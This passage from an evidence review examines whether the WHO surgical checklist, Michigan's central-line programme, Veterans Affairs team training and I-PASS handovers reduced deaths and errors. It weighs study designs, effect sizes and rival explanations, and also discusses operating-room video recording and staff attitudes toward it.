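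The evidence that the checklist reduces deaths was weakest at the four high-income hospitals, which are the most relevant to a rich country deciding whether to adopt it. Deaths there fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Based on each hospital's percentages, there were about 18 deaths before and 11 after, among roughly 1,900 patients in each period, and deaths rose at one of the four hospitals. At the lower-income hospitals, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent, which was significant. Most of the evidence that the checklist saves lives therefore came from the lower-income hospitals, which had often missed basic steps before using it.

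### Ontario

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. This let researchers study the checklist in almost every hospital in the province, including those that might not have volunteered. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had started using the checklist, then compared three months of operations well before that date with three months well after it. Their data covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 operations before the checklist and 106,370 after.

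In Ontario, the rate of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and the complication rate fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010.

The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. An odds ratio here is the odds of dying after the change divided by the odds before it. Because death was rare in this study, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks, so 1 means no change and 0.5 means about half as many deaths. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

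Before the list, about 71 patients died for every 10,000 operations. An odds ratio of 0.80 would lower that by a fifth, to about 57, and an odds ratio of 1.03 would raise it to about 73. Halving the deaths would lower it to about 36, far outside the range. The Ontario results therefore rule out an effect like the pilot's headline figure, at least for the list as Ontario used it. They don't show that the list did nothing, because a fall of one fifth is still within the range, and with this many operations it would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in three months.

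The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison without a control group. But surgery generally gets safer over time, so a background trend would more likely exaggerate the checklist's benefit than hide it. The complication figures are less reliable than the death figures because they came from administrative records. The recorded rate of deep-vein clots more than doubled, from 0.03 to 0.07 percent. A checklist seems unlikely to cause clots, so the increase may reflect chance or a change in recording.

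About 61 percent of the operations were day surgery, and a fifth were on the eye. Few patients die after such operations whatever the team does, so including them could have masked a benefit for sicker patients. Among patients who stayed in hospital, analysed separately, deaths fell from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, a relative fall of 8 percent that was not significant either.

### The Norwegian trial

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals, with 1,100 and 300 beds. Five surgical specialties (orthopaedics, heart and chest surgery, neurosurgery, general surgery and urology) began using a 20-item local version of the checklist three to four weeks apart, in an order drawn at random. Each specialty served as its own control.

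Complications fell from 19.9 percent of 2,212 operations without the list to 11.5 percent of 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts. The second figure leaves out 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of the list after their specialty had adopted it. Teams may be most likely to skip the list when a patient is very ill or the operation is urgent, so the rate for all operations after adoption is a fairer estimate of what a hospital would get by introducing the list. That rate was 12.4 percent, still a large improvement.

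The mix of operations also changed during the trial. Orthopaedics made up a third of the operations without the checklist and more than half of those with it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After the researchers adjusted for specialty, urgency, age, other illness and type of anaesthetic, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.59 to 2.40). But they adjusted the results this way only for the operations with a complete checklist.

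Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the fall was at the smaller hospital, where the rate dropped from 1.9 to 0.2 percent, or from about twelve deaths to one. At the larger hospital, the rate went from 1.4 to 1.3 percent. The trial was far too small to support firm conclusions about deaths.

The Norwegian trial's stepped-wedge design still makes it better evidence on complications than the pilot, though five clusters are very few. The researchers did not calculate how strongly outcomes within a specialty were correlated, so the published interval may be too narrow. Surgeons and ward doctors recorded the complications as part of their usual work, and at least the surgeons must have known whether they were using the checklist.

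In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) later looked for the steps that had improved outcomes at one of the two hospitals. They compared 1,398 operations before the checklist was introduced with 2,304 after. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5 to 63.1 percent, and the use of warming blankets to keep patients warm during surgery rose from 35.3 to 42.4 percent. Surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 percent. Patients who had antibiotics before the incision had about half the odds of infection of those who did not (odds ratio 0.54), and patients with warming blankets had about a quarter of the odds of those without them (0.24).

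These changes in care seem too small to explain most of the improvement. If both steps reduced infections by as much as those odds ratios suggest, giving antibiotics on time to another 9 percent of patients would cut infections by about 5 percent overall, and giving blankets to another 7 percent would cut them by about 7 percent. Together they would account for a fall of roughly 12 percent, but infections actually fell by about 50 percent. By this rough calculation, about three quarters of the improvement came from other items on the list, better teamwork, or causes unrelated to the list.

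### Poor use or inflated early results?

Many critics of the Ontario study assumed that Ontario's hospitals had introduced the checklist badly. In 2019 the *BMJ* published a debate titled *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach, who had led the Ontario study, and Justin Dimick argued that it was. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had led the pilot, disagreed.

Haynes and Gawande argued that a checklist works only if hospitals put real effort into introducing it. They said Ontario had imposed the checklist quickly and the researchers had looked for results too soon. They also cited England, where an early national mandate with little support led to very high rates of documentation but patchy use.

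Two other programmes gave hospitals more help. In South Carolina, hospitals could volunteer for a programme that included coaching and team training. Those that completed it had a 22 percent fall in deaths after inpatient surgery, and the state's other hospitals had no such fall. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 percent during a national safety programme that made the checklist a central part of surgical care. Deaths among patients admitted without surgery did not fall in the same way, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation.

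Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths did not fall across South Carolina as a whole, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme probably differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande largely accepted this, agreeing that teams with the capacity to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well, but said that even these teams need tools. The Scottish comparison is harder to dismiss because it covers a whole country. Still, the checklist was only one part of the Scottish programme, and a comparison with patients who had no surgery can't account for improvements specific to surgery, such as better techniques. Haynes co-wrote both studies.

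The same problem affects studies that compare operations within one hospital. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital in which staff completed the whole list for only 39 percent of operations. Patients with a complete list were much less likely to die than patients treated before the hospital introduced it, but those with a partial list or none were not. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a reply to their critics, they point out that teams tend to omit the list in emergencies, when patients are at the greatest risk. If a team skips the list to save a patient with a ruptured artery and the patient dies, the death makes the list look more effective, even if using it would not have helped.

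They also think the pilot's result was too large to be credible. Earlier research had suggested that perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, and many of the checklist's items, such as marking the surgical site and monitoring oxygen, had been standard in North America for years. This argument is strong for hospitals like those in Ontario but weaker for the pilot's lower-income hospitals, two of which confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud for fewer than one patient in five before they adopted the checklist.

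Some of the criticisms of the Ontario study are weak. Its researchers began measuring outcomes three months after each hospital adopted the list, whereas the pilot's researchers began in the first week. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 had an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the list, although the ministry did not require formal team training. Hospitals that adopted the list early, which were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that adopted it late. However, the hospitals reported their own compliance, so nobody knows how well the teams used the list. Apart from the pilot, the studies that found large effects involved either extensive team training, as in the US Veterans Affairs hospitals, or a much longer list that covered the patient's whole stay.

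The wider research is also inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies of the WHO checklist. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18. None of those four studies was in a developed country. Results from a single hospital can be erratic, as at one Israeli hospital where complications fell while deaths rose from 0.8 to 2.7 percent.

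The review includes a second randomised trial, which Urbach and Dimick missed when they wrote that only one existed. Among 700 patients having digestive surgery in India, 10 percent died without the checklist and 5.7 percent died with it. If the groups were about equal in size, about 35 patients died without the checklist and 20 with it. This supports the view that the checklist can save lives where the risk of death is high, but one trial of this size can't establish it.

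The checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, and the Norwegian trial is the best evidence for this. It is very unlikely to halve deaths in well-equipped hospitals, but it could reduce them by a smaller amount. The 22 percent fall in South Carolina's most committed hospitals is just above the largest reduction consistent with the Ontario data. Urbach and Dimick still want hospitals to use the checklist because they think it improves teamwork and gives nurses a larger part in the conversation.

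*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a review of 300 studies, found a clearer benefit for communication, shared understanding and safety culture than for complications or deaths. Only 38 percent of the studies described at all how teams had completed the checklist, so most can't help explain why it works in some places and not others. In a later trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI that checks clinicians' work likewise improved the process of care without a significant change in patient outcomes.

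### What teams do during the pause

Finding out how teams really use the checklist requires watching them. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports direct observation of 294 operations in British hospitals, where official audits showed high compliance. The observers checked whether the team covered every point, whether everyone was present and whether people took an active part. By that standard, compliance was much lower than the audits suggested.

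Recording systems now let researchers observe checklist use in thousands of operations. The best known is the OR Black Box, which is named after the flight recorder and collects video, sound, the patient's vital signs and data from surgical equipment. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) used it to study 7,243 operations at seven North American academic centres. Teams held a time-out in 98.4 percent of operations and a discussion at the end, which the paper calls a debrief, in 62.3 percent.

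The first of these figures is close to what Ontario's hospitals reported, but it is little evidence of how well teams did the time-out. The typical team held the time-out but left out most of its content, and on average about a quarter of the people in the room carried on with something else. Teams introduced themselves in 42.6 percent of operations. Teams that did so covered 31 percent of the time-out's prompts, compared with 19 percent for the others. Introductions may help people to take part, or careful teams may be more likely both to introduce themselves and to cover more of the prompts.

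Some hospitals have compared recordings with the patient's own record. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, did this for 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen, where the hospital's local list had 28 items and a nurse ticked them off on a computer. The records showed 89 percent of items complete. On the video, staff said 47 percent of them aloud at the right time. The gap varied widely from one item to another:

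| Item | Said aloud at the right time (%) | Ticked in the record (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's identity, at the time-out | 100 | 100 |
| Surgeon's review of critical events | 69 | 91 |
| Anaesthesia staff's review of critical events | 22 | 89 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 11 | 69 |
| Team introductions | 7 | 96 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 4 | 69 |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges, at the sign-out | 42 | 100 |

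The time-out typically lasted about 40 seconds. The team always confirmed who the patient was, and the surgeon usually went over what might go wrong, but anaesthesia staff did so in fewer than a quarter of operations. Staff hardly ever mentioned the risk of heavy blood loss, which was part of the sign-in. Mentioning it would probably have helped in the invented case, where nobody had ordered blood.

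Staff carried out more of the safety steps than the 47 percent figure suggests. They counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, but often too early for the count to qualify as part of the sign-out. They also checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter without mentioning it. The pilots Degani and Wiener observed often did the opposite, giving the right answer without looking at the switch. A silent check is safer than a spoken answer without a check, but nobody else in the room can tell whether it took place.

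Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same gap at a Belgian hospital in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, a study of 212 operations on blood vessels. Staff reported completing 95.5 percent of the time-out items, but recordings showed that they completed 46.8 percent. The more experienced the surgeon, the less likely the team was to start the time-out or finish it properly. This could make the checklist harder to revive, since a junior nurse would have to insist on it with the most senior person in the room.

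These findings make it more plausible that Ontario's teams used only part of the list, but they don't prove it, because no one has comparable recordings from Ontario in 2010. It would also be unfair to assume that teams used the list poorly in Ontario and well in the pilot. Staff in the pilot hospitals missed at least one of the six measured steps for 43 percent of patients, and nobody measured how well they did the other steps.

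### An AI observer in the operating room

Human observers are expensive, and they usually stay for only a few operations, when staff may behave better than usual. A recording system can run all day for months, until people mostly forget about it, and researchers can replay a disputed moment. The OR Black Box, one such system, uses AI to turn the recordings into detailed reports and real-time benchmarks, according to Campbell, Gardner and colleagues (2023) in *Interprofessional staff perspectives on the adoption of OR black box technology*. Its maker, Surgical Safety Technologies, says in *AI in Surgical Safety* (2025) that the AI can track checklist use, the timing of critical steps, and the tone and order of what people say.

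The published evidence is stronger for the recordings than for the AI. Three researchers in Copenhagen and two raters in Belgium watched the videos and scored the checklists themselves. Their studies show that recordings reveal things the paperwork doesn't show, but not that software can judge whether a surgeon's mumbled remark counts as a review of the expected blood loss, or whether a nurse who is opening a packet is also listening.

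The company also cites *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024), which covers 4,581 patients at one American referral centre. According to the summary from Surgical Safety Technologies, patients whose teams scored higher on the checklist were less likely to die or need intensive care, and left hospital sooner. The study found this association by looking back at past operations. As in the Dutch hospital, teams may have rushed the checklist when a patient was already in danger, and measuring the checklist better does not remove that problem.

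In these studies the system was not an AI team member, because it only observed the operation and did not tell anyone that they had skipped the antibiotics. Feedback during the working day may be more useful. AHRQ's patient-safety site PSNet describes a hospital where auditors watched the operating rooms by video. Once staff got real-time feedback, the share of checklists that passed rose as high as 91 percent for the sign-in, 95 percent for the time-out and 84 percent for the sign-out. Staff may also perform the checklist better because they are being filmed, without thinking harder about the patient, so rising scores should be checked against patient outcomes.

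Training can use the recordings too. The company's article describes a 2024 study by Campbell, Abreu and colleagues in which surgical teams practised time-outs and debriefs in a simulation. Their debriefs improved compared with those of teams that had not practised. The researchers also noticed that when surgeons led the discussion, others sometimes fell silent. A count of completed items would not show this, because the surgeon can complete the items alone. In Copenhagen, the gynaecologist did the talking in 96 percent of time-outs.

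Staff expected benefits and harm from the recordings. At the Texas hospital that Campbell and colleagues surveyed, the 47 people who answered the open questions most often hoped for quality improvement, safer care and a more objective review of cases. Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, surveyed 699 operating-room staff in France. Most thought recordings would help with training, but about 80 percent expected more stress, and slightly more expected managers to use the system for surveillance and control. Over three quarters feared someone would use the recordings against them. More than half of the surgical staff and more than half of the anaesthesia staff felt mistrustful about working in a room with recording equipment.

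Only about one in nine of these people had ever worked with the system, so the survey mostly measures expectations rather than experience. People with strong feelings may also have been more likely to finish the questionnaire. Experience and local law seem to affect attitudes, since *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery* reports that Danish staff were neutral or positive about recording, while Canadian staff worried more about data safety and lawsuits.

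Patients tend to be keener on recording than staff. *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* reports that patients and administrators in Ottawa welcomed the system, while clinicians were divided. In the French survey, 85 percent of 132 patients favoured recording. Staff feared that recordings would be used as legal evidence, but 70 percent of the patients who had suffered complications thought they should be available for that purpose, compared with 47 percent of the others.

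This conflict could undermine the checklist, which depends on people admitting that they are unsure or have forgotten something. In a small survey of nurses, *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, one respondent expected colleagues to become "anxious and distracted" under the cameras. A nurse who thinks a lawyer may hear the recording has a reason not to mention a tentative doubt. Aviation partly avoids this problem by having NASA collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes. French staff and patients wanted clear rules on who owns the recordings and how they may be used.

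### The newest evidence

In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the Belgian study, Turley and Brindle (2026) see the difference between reported and observed use as a guide to what teams should work on. They also point out that teams covered fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, but the raters found no significant difference in how well they communicated or how engaged they were. This eases the worry that a screen would stop people from talking to each other. They also think that the checklist depends heavily on surgeons' leadership, and that each hospital should adapt it to its own work.

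No recent trial has settled whether the checklist reduces deaths. It may have the most to offer in poorer countries, where the pilot found its clearest fall in deaths. In *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries*, Phelan, Agbeko and Aregawi (2026) searched for randomised trials of any measure meant to prevent deaths after surgery in those countries. They found 18, with 95,521 patients in all, and judged only four to have a low risk of bias. Deaths fell significantly in four of the 18, none of which tested the WHO checklist. Two tested surgical techniques in China, one a way of managing patients' blood in Brazil, and one a combination of maternal death reviews and better care after caesarean births in Senegal and Mali.

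## Hospital programmes that combined checklists with team training and handover rules

One possible reason that deaths did not clearly fall in Ontario is that a checklist does little unless a hospital also trains people to use it and lets them insist on it. Three large programmes in North America gave staff more than a list. Intensive-care units in Michigan gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a precaution, and infections fell. The Veterans Affairs hospitals, which treat former members of the US armed forces, closed their operating rooms for a day so that whole surgical teams could train together, and deaths fell. Nine children's training programmes taught junior doctors a script for handing over patients, and errors fell. Researchers did not assign hospitals at random in any of the three programmes, so each result could have another explanation.

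### Central-line infections in Michigan

A central line is a narrow tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart, to give drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria into the blood and cause an infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive-care units, causing up to 28,000 deaths.

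Their programme focused on five precautions that US health authorities already recommended. The doctor washes their hands, uses full sterile barriers such as a gown and a large drape, cleans the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, and avoids the vein in the groin if possible. The team removes the line as soon as the patient no longer needs it.

The precautions were not new, so much of the work went into making them easy to follow and awkward to skip. Each unit kept all the supplies in one cart. At the start, only 19 percent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 64 percent had it in the carts. Teams discussed on their daily rounds whether each patient still needed the line. Every unit named at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work and received its own infection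 figures every month.

A nurse was also supposed to watch each insertion with a checklist and stop any doctor who left out a precaution, except in an emergency. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, call this a radical departure, because nurses don't normally supervise doctors. Some doctors complained that they might look stupid in front of colleagues, and some nurses expected doctors to react angrily. The programme's leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them, and told nurses to ring the leaders if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse did, but some said that threatening to call had worked well. A few doctors rang to complain that the programme was stirring up a revolution among the nurses.

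This authority is narrower than the two-challenge rule and probably easier to use. The junior surgeon in the invented bowel operation was unsure, and had to dispute the judgement of a far more experienced colleague. A nurse watching a central line being inserted only has to see whether the drape is in place, as everyone has already agreed it should be.

The leaders put pressure on hospitals too. A senior executive at each hospital had to sign a written commitment. If a unit failed to send in its infection data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still did not arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw, though none did. But they let each unit write its own version of the checklist, as long as it kept the main precautions. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think that this mixture of pressure and local choice explains much of the programme's success. Their theory is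 well informed, since two of the five had led the programme, but their account does not test it, and nobody had studied the units from the inside while the programme was running.

### How far infections fell

The researchers measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one day that one patient has a central line. The mean rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 2.3 in the first three months after units introduced it, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The data came from 103 intensive-care units, and the participating units had 85 percent of Michigan's intensive-care beds.

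Those means exaggerate the change at a typical unit. Half the units with baseline data started at 2.7 or below, so a minority with very high rates must have pulled the mean up to 7.7. The mean fell 82 percent, from 7.7 to 1.4, but the researchers estimated a fall of 66 percent using a statistical model that adjusted for differences between hospitals.

The median rate dropped to zero and stayed there, but this can happen even when most units still have occasional infections. A unit with 500 catheter-days in a quarter, which was about typical, and an underlying rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days would expect 0.7 infections. By chance, it would have none in about half of its quarters.

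The study had no control group, so any general fall in infections would have been credited to the programme. Of the 103 units, 48 also had no baseline data, mostly because they wanted to start at once. The missing data probably did not create the result, since infections fell further, by 85 percent, in the 53 units that reported continuously from the beginning. Infection-control staff who were independent of the units counted the infections, which makes the counts more credible. But Pronovost and colleagues could not afford to observe insertions, so they did not know how often doctors took the precautions or how often nurses stopped them.

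### Matching Michigan

This seems to be roughly what happened when England tried the same thing. Between 2009 and 2011, a government agency ran the Matching Michigan programme in more than 200 intensive-care units. The infection rate in adult units fell 60 percent, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, which was almost exactly Michigan's final rate.

The English units joined in four groups in turn, so researchers could also track units that were still waiting. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that infections fell just as fast in the waiting units as in those that had joined. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had picked up before they came to intensive care also fell at the same pace, although the programme did nothing to prevent them.

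The comparison is imperfect because the waiting units could read about the precautions on a public website, and some may have tried to improve before their turn came. Units also reported their own infections, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that they varied substantially in how they detected and reported them. Still, a programme that works should normally produce some extra improvement when a unit joins, and the researchers found none in England.

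Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme. Staff at one of the 17 said it had transformed their work. Staff at five said it had strengthened efforts already under way, and staff at the other eleven gave it little credit for what they did. In one unit, somebody had crossed out the title on the programme's file and written "Exceeding Michigan." The programme seems to have received little credit mainly because its precautions weren't new. They had been national policy since 2007, and all 19 units, including the two outside the programme, widely followed them.

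The English programme also left out much of what the Michigan leaders had relied on. Michigan's teams met every six months, usually overnight, and talked regularly by telephone. English teams came to two short training events and then rarely heard from one another. Only two of the 17 units consistently used the checklist while a doctor was inserting the line. Others filled it in afterwards, when it was too late to prevent a missed step. The English programme was therefore a weaker version of Michigan's, tested in units that had less room to improve.

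The English result still makes Michigan's harder to interpret, because infections in England fell by 60 percent with no visible contribution from the programme, close to Michigan's 66 percent. There are some reasons to think that the Michigan programme reduced infections beyond any existing trend. Infections were 38 percent below baseline in the first three months after units had introduced it, whereas the English fall took 20 months. The follow-up study, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, found that the low rates lasted for another year and a half.

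Better evidence comes from two later studies that Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite. In a cluster-randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the general trend. Another study compared 95 of the Michigan programme's hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell further in the programme's hospitals, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly further. The programme probably does prevent infections where staff often skip the precautions, but some of Michigan's improvement might well have happened without it.

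### Team training in the Veterans Affairs hospitals

The Veterans Affairs programme tried to change how surgical teams talked to each other during any operation, whereas Michigan's had covered a single procedure. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthesia staff, nurses and technicians could train together in a version of airline CRM adapted for medicine. From then on, the hospital had to hold a briefing before operations and a debriefing after them, both guided by a checklist that it could adapt. Over the following year, coaches interviewed staff by telephone four times to check progress and help with obstacles.

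*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had begun the programme with 34 that had not yet begun it. The sample covered 182,409 operations between 2006 and 2008. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 percent at the trained hospitals and by 7 percent at the others.

The underlying rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, make this look less impressive:

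| | Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | Deaths per 1,000 operations, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 trained hospitals | 17 | 14 |
| 34 untrained hospitals | 15 | 14 |

The two groups ended at the same rate. The trained hospitals improved more because they had started worse, which is what regression to the mean would produce if some of them had just had an unlucky year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the untrained hospitals' change runs from a 20 percent fall to a 6 percent rise, so it doesn't exclude a fall as large as the trained hospitals'. The paper also describes the untrained hospitals' rates as unchanged in one place, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 15 to 14.

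Neily and colleagues tried to correct for the uneven start by sorting the hospitals into four groups with similar characteristics, including initial death rates, and comparing trained with untrained hospitals within each group. In this comparison, the decline in deaths was about 50 percent greater at the trained hospitals. For example, if deaths fell by 10 percent at the untrained hospitals, they would fall by about 15 percent at the trained ones.

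This matching should remove much of the regression to the mean, since hospitals with equally bad starting years should recover by similar amounts. But four groups are a coarse way to match 108 hospitals. In the group least likely to have been trained, the trained hospitals contributed about twice as many operations each as the untrained ones. The years did not fully match either, because the researchers measured change from 2006 to 2007 in the untrained hospitals but from 2007 to 2008 in 32 of the 74 trained ones.

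The dose-response result is the best answer to the sceptic. Hospitals entered the programme at different times, so in the year studied, some had been in it for four quarters and others for only one. Each additional quarter was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations (interval 0.2 to 1.0). A full year would therefore mean about two fewer deaths per 1,000, which matches the difference between the trained hospitals' fall of three and the untrained hospitals' fall of one. Regression to the mean doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a hospital recovering from bad luck should improve just as much whether it trained early or late in the year.

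The link between more quarters of training and fewer deaths could reflect which hospitals went first. Regional directors ranked the available time slots by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals with the most quarters of training may also have been the best organised. Neily and colleagues also found fewer deaths where staff reported holding briefings in more operations, but nobody checked those reports.

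Some of the stories that staff told the coaches suggest how a briefing could save a life. One team learned in a briefing that its patient was on a blood thinner, the fact that never reached the operating room in the invented case. Other teams discovered that they were missing equipment or implants they needed. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, analysed the same programme and found that complications had also fallen, but this result comes from the same hospitals, and the same rival explanations remain possible.

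The training probably prevented some deaths. A reasonable guess is two per 1,000, though the true figure could easily be smaller. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline comparison of 18 percent with 7 percent, but better than most of the evidence for CRM in aviation.

### I-PASS at the change of shift

Briefings help people who are about to work together, but in a handover one doctor goes home and another takes over. They may have only a couple of minutes per patient, and the second doctor won't know anything the first forgets to mention until somebody looks it up. The I-PASS handover script is named after the initials of its five parts.

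Suppose that the woman waiting for bowel surgery had told the night doctor about her blood thinner. At eight in the morning, the night doctor hands over to a colleague:

| Part | What the doctors say |
| --- | --- |
| **I**llness severity | "She's stable, but keep an eye on her." |
| **P**atient summary | "She's 62 and going for a bowel resection at eleven. At six this morning she took her blood thinner by mistake. The operating team doesn't know yet." |
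| **A**ction list | "You need to ring the anaesthetist before nine. I've sent off a clotting test, so check the result by half past." |
| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | "They may postpone. If you can't get hold of the anaesthetist, go down and tell the surgeon yourself. She shouldn't leave the ward until one of them knows." |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | "So she's stable, but she took a blood thinner at six. I ring the anaesthetist before nine and check the clotting, and she stays here until they know. Which drug was it?" |

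The last line is the day doctor's. The night doctor had left out the name of the drug, which the anaesthetist will certainly ask for, and the omission was noticed only because the day doctor had to restate the case in their own words.

Researchers tested the I-PASS handover programme between 2011 and 2013 on children's wards at nine training hospitals in the United States and Canada. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and practised handovers for an hour in role play. Senior doctors then observed real handovers and gave feedback. Most of the hospitals built the I-PASS script into their electronic records, and all ran a publicity campaign with posters and a logo.

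The study covered 10,740 admissions and compared six months before the programme with the same calendar months after it. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handovers took about as long with the script as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

The researchers also read written handover documents and listened to recordings to check whether handovers had changed. Doctors used every part of the script more often than before, including the read-back at the end. This makes it more believable that better handovers caused the fall in errors.

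Without a control group, though, a general improvement in the hospitals could have produced the same fall. The researchers point out that unpreventable harm barely changed, going from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100 admissions. This is evidence against the idea that patients were healthier in the second period, or that staff had become less diligent about reporting harm of every kind. It doesn't rule out the most important rival explanation, that the hospitals were getting safer for some other reason, because that would also have reduced preventable harm and left unpreventable harm about the same.

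The nurses who searched the records for errors knew whether the programme had started. Two doctors who did not know this then classified each incident, but they agreed only about 70 percent of the time before discussing their differences. One category, errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient, fell from 43 to zero. A handover script seems unlikely to have eliminated these errors, and a change in how people recorded or classified them may partly explain the drop.

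Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The largest fall was from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would be about 17 percent instead of 23. At another hospital, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0, possibly by chance. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but at three of them errors did not clearly fall.

Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, but neither medication errors, the largest category in the study, nor procedure errors changed significantly. This makes some sense, because a muddled handover can lead a doctor to misdiagnose a patient, whereas someone can mistype a dose even after a perfect handover. HealthDay's *Better Physician Communication at Shift Change Reduces Errors* nevertheless gives wrong medications and wrong procedures as examples of the errors that the programme reduced.

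The nine-hospital study followed an earlier one at a single hospital, where the same researchers had introduced a prototype of I-PASS and errors had also fallen. They wanted to see whether the result could be repeated. Amy Starmer, one of the researchers, told HealthDay that the method would also suit nurses and surgeons. That is plausible, but the study covered only junior doctors on children's wards and left out intensive care. It is good evidence that I-PASS improves handovers and moderate evidence that it reduces harm.

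### What the hospitals added to the paper

None of these studies can show which part of a programme caused its effect, because every hospital received the whole package. The limited evidence on this comes mostly from differences in how well the same package worked across hospitals, and from the people who ran the programmes.

The Veterans Affairs team found that support from a hospital's leaders was the strongest predictor of whether staff later held briefings and debriefings. *Lesson from the VA's Team Training Program* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2011) also describes sending a nurse and a surgeon to teach together, partly because people take in new ideas more readily from their own profession. The team had worried that hospitals would close their operating rooms for a day of training and then return to old habits the next morning. The coaching calls were meant to prevent this, and staff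 knew that another call was coming.

In The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, Bill Gardner suggests a similar explanation, guessing that many surgeons there were indifferent to the ministry's order. Compulsion can't be the whole problem, since the Veterans Affairs programme was also compulsory for nearly all of its hospitals, but that programme came with a day of training and a year of coaching.

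The I-PASS doctors rehearsed handovers in role play. The Veterans Affairs team added simulated operations late in its programme, after deciding that lectures and videos were not enough. Michigan's staff learned mostly through telephone coaching and workshops. The Michigan results suggest that rehearsal is less important for a short list of physical steps than for learning a new way of talking.

Whether feedback works depends on whether staff believe the figures. In the one English unit that Matching Michigan transformed, staff had assumed they had no real problem with infections, and were shocked to find their rate was high. Doctors at some other units dismissed high rates as bad data. Staff at some units took low rates as proof that nothing needed to change, although they had not always counted infections carefully enough to know their true rate. Only three of the 17 participating units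 displayed their infection rate where staff could see it.

The authority to stop a colleague seems to be the hardest part of the Michigan programme to copy. Nurses there were backed by the programme's leaders and, in principle, by their hospital's chief executive. In England, one junior doctor described putting in central lines with gloves as the only precaution, because the consultant on duty did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected. A checklist can't protect a junior doctor in that position unless other senior staff are willing to back them.

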